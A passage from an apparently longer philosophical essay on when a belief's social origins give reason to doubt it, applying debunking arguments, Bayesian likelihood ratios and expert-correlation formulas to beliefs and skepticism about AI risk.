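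Some critics say that the strong programme refutes itself. They argue that if all beliefs have social causes, so does belief in the strong programme, and therefore nobody should accept it. Bloor correctly replied in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* that this conclusion follows only if a social cause discredits a belief, which the programme's supporters deny.

The objection is stronger against the relativism that Barnes and Bloor added to their method. They wrote that it makes no sense to call some standards really rational as opposed to "merely locally accepted as such". If that claim is itself only locally accepted, a philosopher with other standards can ignore it, and if it is rational for everyone, it is false. Kusch replies for the sociologists that a reason needs some context to give it meaning but can spread to other contexts, and might even become universally accepted. But even universal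 acceptance would not answer the philosopher's question of whether the claim is right.

The case studies don't depend on this relativism. Kusch observes that in practice the sociologists question one scientific claim at a time and take the rest of science for granted. Someone studying Millikan talks freely about atoms and electric currents. The sociologists are also confident realists about society, and treat classes and interests as real things with real effects.

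### Symmetry and the criticism of ideology

Philosophers worried that the strong programme might discredit science, but other scholars complained that it could not discredit anything. William Lynch makes this complaint in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* (2022), in a dispute with the social epistemologist Steve Fuller. Marxists and others had long practised ideology critique, which means showing that a widely held belief serves powerful interests and conceals that it does so. Lynch argues that the symmetry principle made sociologists of science professionally averse to this work and helped them keep openly political approaches out of their field.

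He also thinks that strict symmetry leaves people with two bad options: "either experts are always right or experts are always wrong". If a scientific consensus has only social reasons behind it, and no good ones, then an outsider has no grounds to challenge it. Lynch says Harry Collins reached this position. But the experts have no grounds for their authority either, and Fuller concludes that the public may reject it. Fuller extended symmetry from disputes among scientists to society at large, and used it to defend intelligent design as a serious competitor to evolution.

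In his reply, *Symmetry in World Historic Perspective*, Fuller compares the principle to the impartiality of a judge, who should not let what she already knows of a case's history bias how she classifies it. But an impartial judge still gives a verdict, and Lynch complains that the sociologists never do.

Lynch would drop symmetry, accept that all knowledge grows out of social practice, and ask who benefits from a claim. But conspiracy theorists ask this too. He mentions people who accused health agencies of malice towards the country during the pandemic, rather than just of using a poor method. To separate his criticism from theirs, he has to say which beliefs are better supported, which requires evidence about viruses as well as about interests.

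Lynch concludes that critics can't overturn an entrenched scientific view without essentially building their own laboratory. One of his examples is AIDS activists, who criticised the strict protocols for drug trials and got some of them changed. When the looser trials failed to find effective treatments quickly enough, the activists moved away from that criticism. Another example is Gary Taubes, who promotes low-carbohydrate diets and had to raise money for an institute to test them.

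### What this means for critics of the AI risk belief

Suppose a critic who admires Shapin's work traces the belief in AI risk to friendships around San Francisco and grants from a few rich donors, and presents this as a reason to doubt it. If she keeps the symmetry principle, she must explain the skeptics' views in the same way, since they also have friends and employers. Her history may be excellent, but it no longer discredits anyone.

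If symmetry were extended to the social sciences, she would lose the causal story as well as the exposure. Steve Woolgar and Bruno Latour extended it this way in the 1980s. As Lynch describes it, they treated "interests" as something people attribute to one another during a dispute, and an interest of that kind can't explain the dispute.

She could drop symmetry and go back to something like Laudan's rule, under which social causes explain only what good reasons can't. But then she must first show that good reasons don't explain the belief. She might argue, for example, that an AI would have no motive to resist correction, or that people could easily switch it off. If she succeeds, that argument already discredits the belief. The friendships and grants then help explain why so many intelligent people were mistaken, but they add little to the case against them. In the same way, Heaven's history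 adds little to his technical doubts about AGI.

She could try to make the narrower argument that one particular cause of the belief was not truth-sensitive. This is consistent with symmetry and does not require her to settle how dangerous AI is. If a donor paid only for alarming conclusions, and researchers suppressed reassuring results to keep their grants, that would be a good reason to discount what they published and an independent reason to think the belief unfounded. She would need documents or testimony to establish this, because the existence of the grants is not enough.

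Believers face the same choice when they explain their opponents' views. An engineer who dismisses Heaven's history as a genetic fallacy, and then says that skeptics are only protecting their stock options, violates symmetry by using the kind of argument he rejects when it is applied to his own side. To discredit the skeptics this way, he too would have to show that they would have said the same thing whatever the AI systems did.

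## When learning the cause of a belief gives reason to doubt it

A critic who wants to discredit a belief by pointing to one of its causes needs a way to tell which causes give reason to doubt a belief and which don't. The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a hard case in his own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and there he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction. An analytic sentence, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true just because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "most bachelors own a frying pan", also depends on how the world is. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the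 same arguments.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) describes why this disturbed him. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have been just as confident of the opposite view, and he wrote that having gone to Oxford was "no reason to think that the distinction is sound". But upbringing also influences nearly everyone's politics and religion, and he did not think such beliefs were normally irrational.

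### Undermining and blocking

Learning where a belief came from sometimes strengthens it. A man who vaguely thinks a bridge is closed becomes surer when he remembers reading it in a council notice. If he remembers instead that he heard it from a neighbour who always gets such things backwards, he has evidence that the bridge is open, which philosophers say *rebuts* his belief. Most arguments from social origin are meant only to *undercut* a belief, that is, to remove its support without supporting the opposite.

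A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it was caused. In a 2010 paper on remarks of the form "you just believe that because…", the philosopher Roger White distinguished two kinds. A *blocking* debunker holds that the cause prevented the belief from ever being justified. An *undermining* debunker allows that the believer may have been justified at first, but holds that she loses her justification when she learns the cause.

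A false account of what caused a belief can still undermine its justification. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) gives the example of Charlotte, who sees a red book on a laboratory table. Her chemistry teacher, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that a red light is making everything on the table look red. Many epistemologists would say that Charlotte should stop believing that the book is red, even if there is no such light. In the same way, a well-told but inaccurate history of the AI risk belief could give a trusting reader a real reason to doubt the belief. She would regain her justification if she learned that the history was wrong.

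White suspected that much of the force of such stories comes from disagreement. In his view, Cohen's worry should be that intelligent people who know the arguments reject his conclusion. White tested this by imagining that Harvard had no graduate students, but that Cohen had good reason to think any it admitted would reject the distinction. He granted that Cohen should still worry, and explained this as a worry about what those students would think.

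Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If an evil dictator had brainwashed an entire population into a belief, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing should still doubt it. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence that one has made an error. This seems right in general, though White's diagnosis fits Cohen's own case well, since Cohen began to worry only when he noticed what the Harvard graduates thought. When a critic of the AI risk belief says that its adherents would think differently if they had different friends, this may add nothing to the fact that many informed people disagree with them.

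### A 50% chance of distortion

Vavova defines an *irrelevant influence* on a person's belief as something that influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. For example, being born in San Francisco may have influenced Elise's views on gay rights, but it is irrelevant to whether those views are correct, though it is highly relevant to a friend's belief about where she was born. The definition deliberately leaves open whether an irrelevant influence is a problem for the belief.

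To find out when it does, she imagines an experiment. You watch a video and then read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data seem to show overwhelmingly that they do, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that they showed half of the participants a video with subliminal cues, which primed them to read the data in a particular way. All the primed participants came to believe what the cues suggested. The experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

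There is now a 50% chance that you were primed, so you should be less confident about the puppy. It would be absurd to reply that, since pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have been lucky enough to be in the other group. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar reply. He thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could consider herself lucky that her upbringing had inclined her towards it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own errors, as long as that evidence was about them rather than the subject.

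The 50% figure is the chance that you were primed, not the chance that pet therapy fails. The data may be excellent, and a primed participant may have reached the right conclusion. But after the letter, you can no longer be sure that you interpreted the data properly. You could regain that assurance by asking a statistician who never saw the video to check.

The experimenter might also have been primed, but she has no particular reason to think so and can ignore the possibility. Vavova makes the same point with another pair of cases. If a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, you have learned nothing new, but if she confesses that she flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you have a lot to worry about. The mere possibility of error is not enough reason to doubt a belief, because any belief could be mistaken, and if we doubted them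 all, we would have nothing left with which to judge any particular doubt.

She draws the *Good Independent Reason Principle* from these cases. Under this principle, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence accordingly, insofar as you can. Being mistaken here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as being wrong. The reason has to be independent of the disputed belief and of the arguments and evidence for it. So you can't rely on pet therapy's effectiveness, or the data that seemed to prove it, to show that you read the data well, but you can use anything else you know, such as how priming works or how the experimenters assigned people to groups.

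Under this principle, whether Cohen should have become less confident depends on what he knew about the two schools. He thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. Their graduates disagreed, so at least one school was leading its students to the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He should have become less confident. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could have blamed Harvard without assuming anything about the distinction, because students are more likely to adopt a charismatic teacher's opinions uncritically.

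The principle puts the burden of proof on the doubter. Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which a person must lower her confidence unless she has independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken. She argues that nobody can independently rule out being a brain in a vat, so the rule would undermine nearly every belief.

Her more lenient rule also has an awkward consequence. She imagines a Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left from which to judge his own reliability, so he need not revise his belief in it under her principle. She accepts this because she means the rule only for errors about particular matters. But the more of a person's outlook depends on one belief, the harder it is to give her an independent reason to doubt it. Someone who has built her career, friendships and politics around the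 belief that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is nonsense, may therefore be partly exempt from revising that belief.

### Tests that condemn too much

Other philosophers have looked for a single defect that every successful debunking argument exposes. Egeland (2022) thinks there isn't one, and gives counterexamples to several candidates in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*.

Richard Joyce, who wants to debunk moral beliefs, proposed that a belief loses its justification when we can completely explain why someone holds it without assuming that it is true. The philosopher Shaun Nichols replied with a counterexample. A man believes that he will go to work at eight tomorrow, and his intentions and expectations fully explain why he believes it. The explanation doesn't assume that he will go, yet his belief is justified, and would be even if a train strike he couldn't have foreseen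 kept him at home. Under Joyce's test, every forecast would lose its justification, including forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe and forecasts that it won't.

Whether someone was lucky to get a belief right also fails as a test of whether the belief is justified. Egeland describes a world in which everyone wears lenses from infancy that swap the colours they see. Because of a manufacturing mistake, one person's lenses swap the colours twice, so she sees them correctly. Egeland thinks her beliefs about colour are still justified, even though she was very lucky.

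A third candidate is *insensitivity*. A belief is insensitive if the person would still hold it even if it were false. White's counterexample is a juror who has seen fingerprints, eyewitness reports and matching DNA, and justifiably concludes that the defendant is guilty. She must then also believe that nobody planted the evidence. That belief is insensitive, because if somebody had planted the evidence, she would have seen the same things and still believed that nobody had. But it would be strange to call the belief unjustified.

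This example bears on whether a cause is truth-sensitive, a question that seems similar to the insensitivity test. The juror cannot tell from the evidence in court whether someone planted it. She dismisses a frame-up because such elaborate plots are rare. So a cause that is not truth-sensitive gives a belief no support, but the belief may have other support. In an example from Srinivasan, the other evidence points the opposite way. Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. Going by Mary's word alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50%. But you have just seen Liz in Oxford, so it would be silly to rely only on what Mary says.

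Egeland concludes that debunking arguments share a simple form, and that whether one succeeds depends on how it explains the belief's cause. This fits the examples of the hypnotist, the priming experiment and the charismatic professors, each of which undermines a belief in a different way.

### What was the believer's method?

Srinivasan is more pessimistic about such arguments. She thinks that in many of them, the debunker claims a belief comes from a cause that is indifferent to truth, such as vanity, culture or evolution. This means we have no independent reason to expect the cause to tend to produce true beliefs on the subject. Even if this is true, the debunker still has to say which requirement of knowledge the belief violates.

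She considers *safety* the most promising answer. On this view, people know something only if they could not easily have formed a false belief by a sufficiently similar method. If someone reads the right time from a stopped clock, their belief is true but unsafe, because a glance a few minutes later would have misled them. Unlike the insensitivity test, safety does not require considering far-fetched situations. Someone's belief that they are not a brain in a vat is safe so long as nobody is likely to put them in one.

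Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that her feminism is a product of left-wing indoctrination, and that with a different education she would have believed otherwise. Whether this gives her reason to doubt her feminism depends on what method she used to form the belief. The critic says she believed whatever her political upbringing taught her, a method that could easily have led her to false beliefs. She answers that she reflected on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. The critic will say that she can call this a better method only by assuming that feminism is true, but he is assuming that she lacks knowledge when he classes her method with indoctrination. She concludes that there is no neutral way to describe her method.

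This resembles the fake barn problem, where a method's reliability depended on the choice of county or province. But it may be less severe than she thinks, because people can sometimes find out what someone's method is. Suppose an experimenter takes several arguments for alarming conclusions, plants an error in half of the arguments, and gives them all to a believer in AI risk. If the believer catches the errors, it is unfair to say that they just believe whatever their friends believe. If they accept every argument their friends endorse and reject the rest, that description looks accurate. The experimenter does not need to know how dangerous AI is to run this test. People may still disagree about how similar two methods must be, but that is a smaller dispute.

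Srinivasan's other objection is that general debunking arguments are self-defeating. If beliefs that depend on a person's education are unjustified, so are beliefs about what justification requires. She observes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. Some debunkers say that their premises come from good scientific practice, not philosophical intuition. Srinivasan answers that nobody has tested in a laboratory whether strong evidence of unreliability obliges a person to abandon a belief, and that some epistemologists deny that it does.

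She acknowledges that this does not make the debunker's conclusion false, but only prevents him from giving anyone a reason to accept it. The objection also has little force against narrower arguments. Someone who claims that a particular video distorted people's reading of some data is not condemning her own belief, because the claim does not imply that all education distorts. The same is true of a critic of the AI risk belief who shows that a donor paid only for alarming conclusions.

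Someone who keeps a belief despite its history must think she has had what Srinivasan calls good *genealogical luck*. This is often unobjectionable, since anyone born after Darwin, for example, is luckier than Paley was. It is more uncomfortable when those who disagree are equally intelligent, informed and sincere, because calling them unlucky can seem arrogant. Srinivasan nevertheless thinks calling them unlucky is sometimes right. Suppose you learn that Robert, a friend whose judgement you have always trusted, finds homosexuality immoral, and that no argument will move him. Srinivasan thinks you should conclude that his judgement is impaired on this subject, even though your only reason is that he is wrong about it.

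Vavova's principle rules out this reasoning. Robert's case is a good objection to applying the principle without exception, but it is persuasive because most readers will be so certain that Robert is wrong. Few people are entitled to be that certain about what machines will do in 2040, so someone who dismisses her opponents on the subject ought to have another reason.

### More than one reasonable answer

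Cohen's worry assumes that at least one group of graduates had reasoned badly, but perhaps both were reasonable. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends it with the example of palaeontologists who have read the same papers and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems harsh to call half of them irrational. She explains such disagreements by differences in *epistemic standards*, or ways of weighing evidence. One scientist might care most about simplicity and another about how much a theory explains.

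She then asks what exactly should worry a person who learns of an irrelevant influence. Suppose that you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher flipped a coin to decide whether to put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee. You should doubt your answer, and there are two possible explanations of why:

- Setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your belief is *irrational*.
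- Setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your belief is *false*.

The choice of explanation doesn't matter for the drug, but it matters a great deal for a woman who believes in God because of the religious community that raised her. Suppose that the evidence permits both theism and atheism, and that a different community would have given her equally rational standards that favoured atheism. Her belief would then have been rational whichever community raised her, so she can keep her faith if only irrationality should worry her. But if the chance of falsehood should worry her, she can't keep it, because without her religious reasoning she has no grounds for thinking that her community got it right.

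Schoenfield argues that only irrationality should worry her. She imagines a perfectly rational caveman who has never met anyone and comes to believe in God after long thought, knowing that the same evidence also permits atheism. If he sets his reasoning aside, he too has no grounds for expecting to be right. The second explanation therefore implies that he should give up his belief, although no one has influenced him. It implies the same whenever evidence permits opposite conclusions, so a permissivist has to reject it.

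An opponent could reverse this argument and say that the caveman should suspend judgement and that permissivism is false. Even if permissivism is true, it defends only some differences of opinion. The evidence about AI might permit one careful person to put the chance of extinction at 5% and another at 20%, and neither would be at fault for having learned her way of weighing it from her teachers. It does not follow that the evidence also permits one in a million or 95%. Vavova adds that a permissivist can still violate her own standards through bias or wishful thinking, and a belief's history may be evidence that she has.

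Schoenfield suspects that this is what happened to Cohen. He was an adult when he arrived at Oxford and already had standards of reasoning, which may have had implications for the analytic/synthetic distinction. If people at Oxford merely talked him into accepting the distinction, that belief might conflict with his standards. Beliefs from childhood are less likely to conflict with the rest of a person's outlook, because the rest developed around them.

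### "You believe in AI risk only because you read LessWrong"

LessWrong is an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, and its members have written a great deal about the dangers of AI. Suppose a programmer who started reading it at thirty now holds the AI risk belief, and a skeptical colleague points out that she would not hold it if she had never read the forum. (How far the forum explains other people's beliefs is a separate, empirical question.)

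His remark alone gives her little reason to doubt her belief. She may have learned from the forum as most people learned from a teacher that Paris is the capital of France. In White's terms, the forum blocked her justification if she absorbed its mood without understanding what she read or having reason to trust it. If she had good reason to trust it, the colleague undermines her belief by showing her that the moderators deleted the best objections. Under Vavova's principle, he must also give her a reason that she can assess without relying on her opinions about AI. She could defend the forum by citing its record on other subjects, but not by saying that it was right about AI. Egeland would also want the details before giving a verdict.

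The accounts give different answers if the colleague also shows that the forum's readers and equally able programmers who don't read it know the same arguments, but that most of the readers accept the AI risk belief and most of the others reject it. White would say that her problem is now just that informed people disagree with her, and that the forum's role is incidental. By Vavova's principle, she should become less confident unless she has independent grounds for thinking that the non-readers are the ones who are wrong. Srinivasan would allow that she might still know that AI is dangerous, in which case she was lucky to find the forum, though the colleague would have to think himself equally lucky to have missed it.

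For Schoenfield, the answer depends on whether the arguments permit both conclusions. If they don't, the programmer should worry that her conclusion is the irrational one. If they do, she can probably keep her belief, though she came to the forum as an adult and may have accepted something there that conflicts with her older standards. On this account, a woman who had read LessWrong since she was twelve would have less to worry about. That seems backwards, because a twelve-year-old has fewer standards of her own for noticing that a forum is misleading her.

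## How much a belief's origin should change a probability

If the programmer has reason to doubt what she learned on LessWrong, she still needs to know how much to doubt it. Probability theory gives an answer for someone who hears a warning and has to decide what it is worth. The answer depends on the warning's *likelihood ratio*:

P(warning | claim true) / P(warning | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would give the warning if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would give it if the claim were false. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, call this ratio a natural measure of how informative a piece of evidence is. A ratio above 1 should raise the hearer's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged.

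### An invented warning

A woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will escape its operators' control. This is her *prior*, her probability before she hears any warning. An engineer then warns her that it will escape. She thinks there is an 80% chance he would say so if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the system would escape in 100, and he would warn her in 80 of them. It would not escape in the other 900, and he would warn her in 180 of them. So 80 of his 260 warnings would be correct, and her probability should rise to about 31%.

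Then she learns that he sells security software for AI systems, and decides that he would warn with probability 0.7 even if the claim were false. Now 630 of the 900 false cases produce a warning, so only 80 of the 710 warnings are correct, and her probability should be 11%. The table adds other sources, also with invented figures.

| Source | Warns if true | Warns if false | Ratio | 10% becomes |
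|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 11% |
| Warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| Warns more readily when the claim is false | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Loses money by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |

Discounting the engineer's warning takes the woman back towards 10%, but not below it. To go lower, she would need to think that he warns more readily when the claim is false. An interest in alarm doesn't imply that, because it makes him more likely to warn whether the claim is true or false. A rival manufacturer might warn more readily when the claim is false if he criticised only products good enough to threaten his sales. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call such a source *anti-reliable*. Their example is a used-car dealer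 whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer the other.

Someone who learns that her evidence is worthless should return to her prior, which need not be low or 50%. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that the wall next door is red, goes in, sees a wall that looks red, and then learns that her colour vision does no better than chance. She should go back to 80%, or to 40% if she started there. Likewise, a critic who showed that every warning about AI was worthless would return people to the probability they should have had without the warnings. He would need first-order evidence to show that this probability was close to zero.

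### Trusting a source that says something surprising

People also judge a source by what it claims. Collins and colleagues told people, for example, that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and attributed the claim to either a nurse or a drug addict. They found that people trust a source less when it makes an unexpected claim.

It can be reasonable to trust a source less because it says something you find improbable. In one model, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one flips a coin to decide what to say. Suppose two people both think a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, but one gives a claim a probability of 10% and the other 90%. If the source then asserts the claim, the first person should think the source 17% likely to be reliable and the second 64%. So people who disagree about AI will also come to disagree about whom to trust, even if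 both sides reason well.

The first hearer should still raise her probability for the claim itself from 10% to 25%. If she used her lowered trust to discount the same warning again, she would count the claim's implausibility twice and end up at 13%. Someone who thinks "only a crank would say that, and I don't listen to cranks" makes this mistake.

Often a source only reports what somebody else found, such as the result of a company's private safety test. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, adds a "lie factor" for this, which compares how often a witness reports evidence that doesn't exist with how often he correctly reports evidence that does. The witness's reliability limits how much his report should change a probability, however good the evidence is, as *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) shows with reports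 about chips drawn from an urn. If an employee reports test results truthfully 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of his report can't exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4, even if the test itself would settle the question.

### Why some social causes deserve more trust

As Lewens argued, an analyst can follow the symmetry principle and still trust some social causes more than others. Likelihood ratios measure how much more. Suppose that in one field a claim survives peer criticism with probability 0.6 if true and 0.1 if false. In another field, where young researchers depend for their jobs on the people they would have to criticise, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. In both fields, a sociologist could explain the acceptance of true and false claims by the same type of cause, namely how colleagues responded to them. But survival has a likelihood ratio of 6 in the first field and only about 1.1 in the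 second. The sociologist's account explains why people accepted a claim, but the ratio also depends on how often they would have accepted it if it had been false.

Even when the ratio is high, an accepted claim can be improbable. If only one in ten claims proposed in the first field is true, 60% of those that survive criticism will still be false. Criticism of forecasts about AI may also have a lower ratio than criticism of laboratory results, because critics can't check a forecast by repeating an experiment.

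The reconciliation fails if the world doesn't influence what scientists believe. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman 2001) considers a view that the philosopher Philip Kitcher attributes to Latour and Woolgar, on which scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists. Scientists would then be just as likely to agree on a hypothesis if it were false as if it were true, so outsiders could learn nothing about its truth from their agreement. Bloor's first tenet avoids this result because it says that beliefs also have non-social causes.

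### When many people share a source

Goldman also asks whether a novice should side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers' opinions.

Even if a second expert doesn't always follow the first, his agreement adds nothing if he would agree 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. It is evidence for the claim only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. After the disinterested engineer's warning, the woman's probability was 31%. If a second engineer would agree with him 80% of the time either way, it should stay at 31%. If he would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, it should rise to 47%. If he formed his opinion independently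 and has the same ratio of 4 as the first engineer, it should rise to 64%.

The two can be independent in this sense even if they have spoken. Goldman describes an expert who hears another's reasons, thinks of objections the other had missed, and finds that the objections fail. His agreement counts as evidence because he might have rejected the claim. So if a LessWrong reader seriously tries to refute a claim she found there and still believes it, her belief adds some evidence.

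For numerical estimates there is a formula for how much agreement is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* experts give estimates and the correlation between any two is *r*, the equivalent number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts count as 100/30.7, or about 3, independent experts. The first ten count as 2.7, and the other ninety add only about half an expert more. The total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 3.3, however many experts are added.

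The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is correlated to the same degree, and that their errors follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The correlation must also be between their *errors*. Accurate thermometers in ten gardens rise and fall together because they all follow the weather, which is no reason to distrust them. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They attribute such figures to similar training and shared information. Some of that agreement may arise because the experts are right, but shared training and information can also lead everyone to the same mistake.

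If the opinions of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent opinions. This is only an illustration, since a signature is not a numerical estimate and the true correlation is unknown. Even with that correlation, the statement would still have value as evidence, because three independent warnings like the disinterested engineer's would take the woman from 10% to 88%. The opinions of skeptics who learned from the same teachers to regard the danger as science fiction are also correlated, so a critic who applies this formula to the signatories should apply it to those skeptics too.

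### Arguments that a hearer can check

Everything so far concerns hearers who rely on somebody's word. Imagine instead that a paint company pays a chemist to show that its solvent is safe in a closed room, and that he publishes his calculation. A reader who can check every step and look up every figure no longer needs to know who paid him. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, author's motives) = P(claim | argument).

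His motives matter again if he could have left something out. For example, the paint may contain a second solvent he didn't mention, or he may have run ten tests and published the best two. A reader can verify everything on the page and still be misled by what is missing. An author's interest is then a reason to look for omissions, and a reader who has looked thoroughly can disregard that interest.

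Few people can check a whole argument about AI. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for a person who cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Anyone can follow the story of King Midas, but the claim that current training methods give AI systems unintended goals is esoteric for most readers. Goldman thinks such readers can still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent never answers hers, that is some evidence that she knows more. He warns that fluency can come from practice at debating. A listener who uses an argument this way is still relying partly on testimony, because she is judging the speaker.

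A reader who has checked an argument herself may still worry that something distorted her reasoning. The likelihood ratio is less helpful for this worry than for deciding how far to trust other people. In Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her gauges and reasons correctly that she very probably does. Then ground control tells her, wrongly, that lack of oxygen has reduced her reasoning to guesswork. Many philosophers say that she should go back to about 50%. But before take-off she would have said that, given those gauge readings, the state of her brain has no bearing on how much fuel there is. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, she should therefore stay confident. Schoenfield finds that treating one's reasoning like a faulty instrument does not fully resolve the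 conflict between these two answers.

### Judging who is biased

The woman in the example simply decided that the engineer would raise a false alarm with probability 0.7. If the right figure was 0.3, her own probability should have been 23% rather than 11%. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that people are rarely in a good position to make such judgements about those who disagree with them.

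He considers four ways to conclude that an opponent is biased. He rejects outright the argument that since I am right and she is well informed, only bias can explain her mistake. That argument would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows more. Another way is to point out that she has seen compelling evidence and ignored it. This works against a member of the Flat Earth Society who has seen photographs from space, but most disputes have no evidence that strong.

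A more promising way is to identify something that tends to distort judgement. Suppose you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest. The man beside you disagrees, but you learn that he is Aksel's father, so you can reasonably discount his opinion. If he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, however, that training may cancel the bias. Ballantyne calls such training an *enlightening* factor and doubts that people usually look for such factors in their opponents. For example, someone who dismisses an AI company employee's warning because the employee owns shares may never ask whether colleagues would have corrected an exaggeration.

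The last way is to reason that one side must be biased and that it isn't mine. Ballantyne draws on research into the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. They judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals bias. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so an informed person who disagrees looks prejudiced to them. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than supporters did. People also tend to overrate themselves. In a 1977 study, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

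Knowing about the blind spot does not remove it. A pilot who fears she is short of oxygen needs a detector, because she may feel clear-headed even if she is. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but people who try too hard often end up more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that we should discount opponents less often and hold our controversial opinions with less confidence.

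He accepts that some cases are easy, such as Aksel's father and climate researchers paid by the oil industry. Measurement can make more cases easy, since comparing industry-funded studies with independent ones lets us estimate bias instead of guessing at it. His argument is also strongest against people who have already taken a side. Someone with no opinion about AI has less reason to flatter herself by finding one side biased, though she may still have a poor understanding of what biases people.

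### The four questions

The four questions about arguments from social origin can now be put in terms of the engineer's warning:

1. **Does the evidence bear out the causal story?** If the woman thinks it only 50% likely that the engineer's business affects what he says, she should average the two false-alarm rates, 0.2 and 0.7. That gives 0.45, and she should be at 16% rather than 11%.
2. **Is the cause truth-sensitive?** It is if the likelihood ratio is above 1, and the higher the ratio, the more the warning is worth.
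3. **Does the belief rest on testimony, or on an argument that others can check?** The engineer's motives matter for the steps that she takes on trust and for anything he may have left out.
4. **Does the same story apply to the rival belief?** Suppose that an investor, speaking independently, assures her that the system will not escape. He would say so with probability 0.8 if that were true and, because of his investment, 0.7 if it were false. If she discounts both men for their interests, she stays at 10%. If she discounts only the engineer and treats the investor as disinterested, with a false-assurance rate of 0.2, she falls to 3%. If she discounts only the investor, she rises to 28%.

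## AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary and as an expectation

The engineer and the investor disagree about whether an AI system will escape, but both may assume that AI will be enormously powerful. Sociologists study where such shared pictures of the future come from and what people do because of them. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They define it as a vision of a desirable future that people hope to reach through science and technology. A group shares the vision, institutions stabilise it by building it into their plans and budgets, and people perform it in public, for example in speeches and government strategies.

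In *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society explains that one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Companies, foundations and campaign groups can have imaginaries, as governments can. The program also discusses dystopias, and gives *Frankenstein* as an example of an artistic vision that entered a widely shared imaginary. The concept may therefore also cover a future in which AI kills everyone, although the word "desirable" in its definition seems to exclude one.

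Stephen Hilgartner, who studied synthetic biology, called the earlier stage a *vanguard vision*, the picture of the future that the people closest to developing a technology put forward before the rest of society has accepted it. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, finds it odd to treat a vision as a different kind of thing once a community adopts it. For judging a forecast, at least, adoption matters only when people's acceptance changes what happens.

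The *sociology of expectations* examines similar questions more closely, studying how promises and fears about a technology steer money, attention and work in the present. Harro van Lente, who helped found the field, describes its subject in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* as the informal production and circulation of expectations, as distinct from official foresight exercises. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology has shown any practical use, because someone has to keep investing in it anyway.

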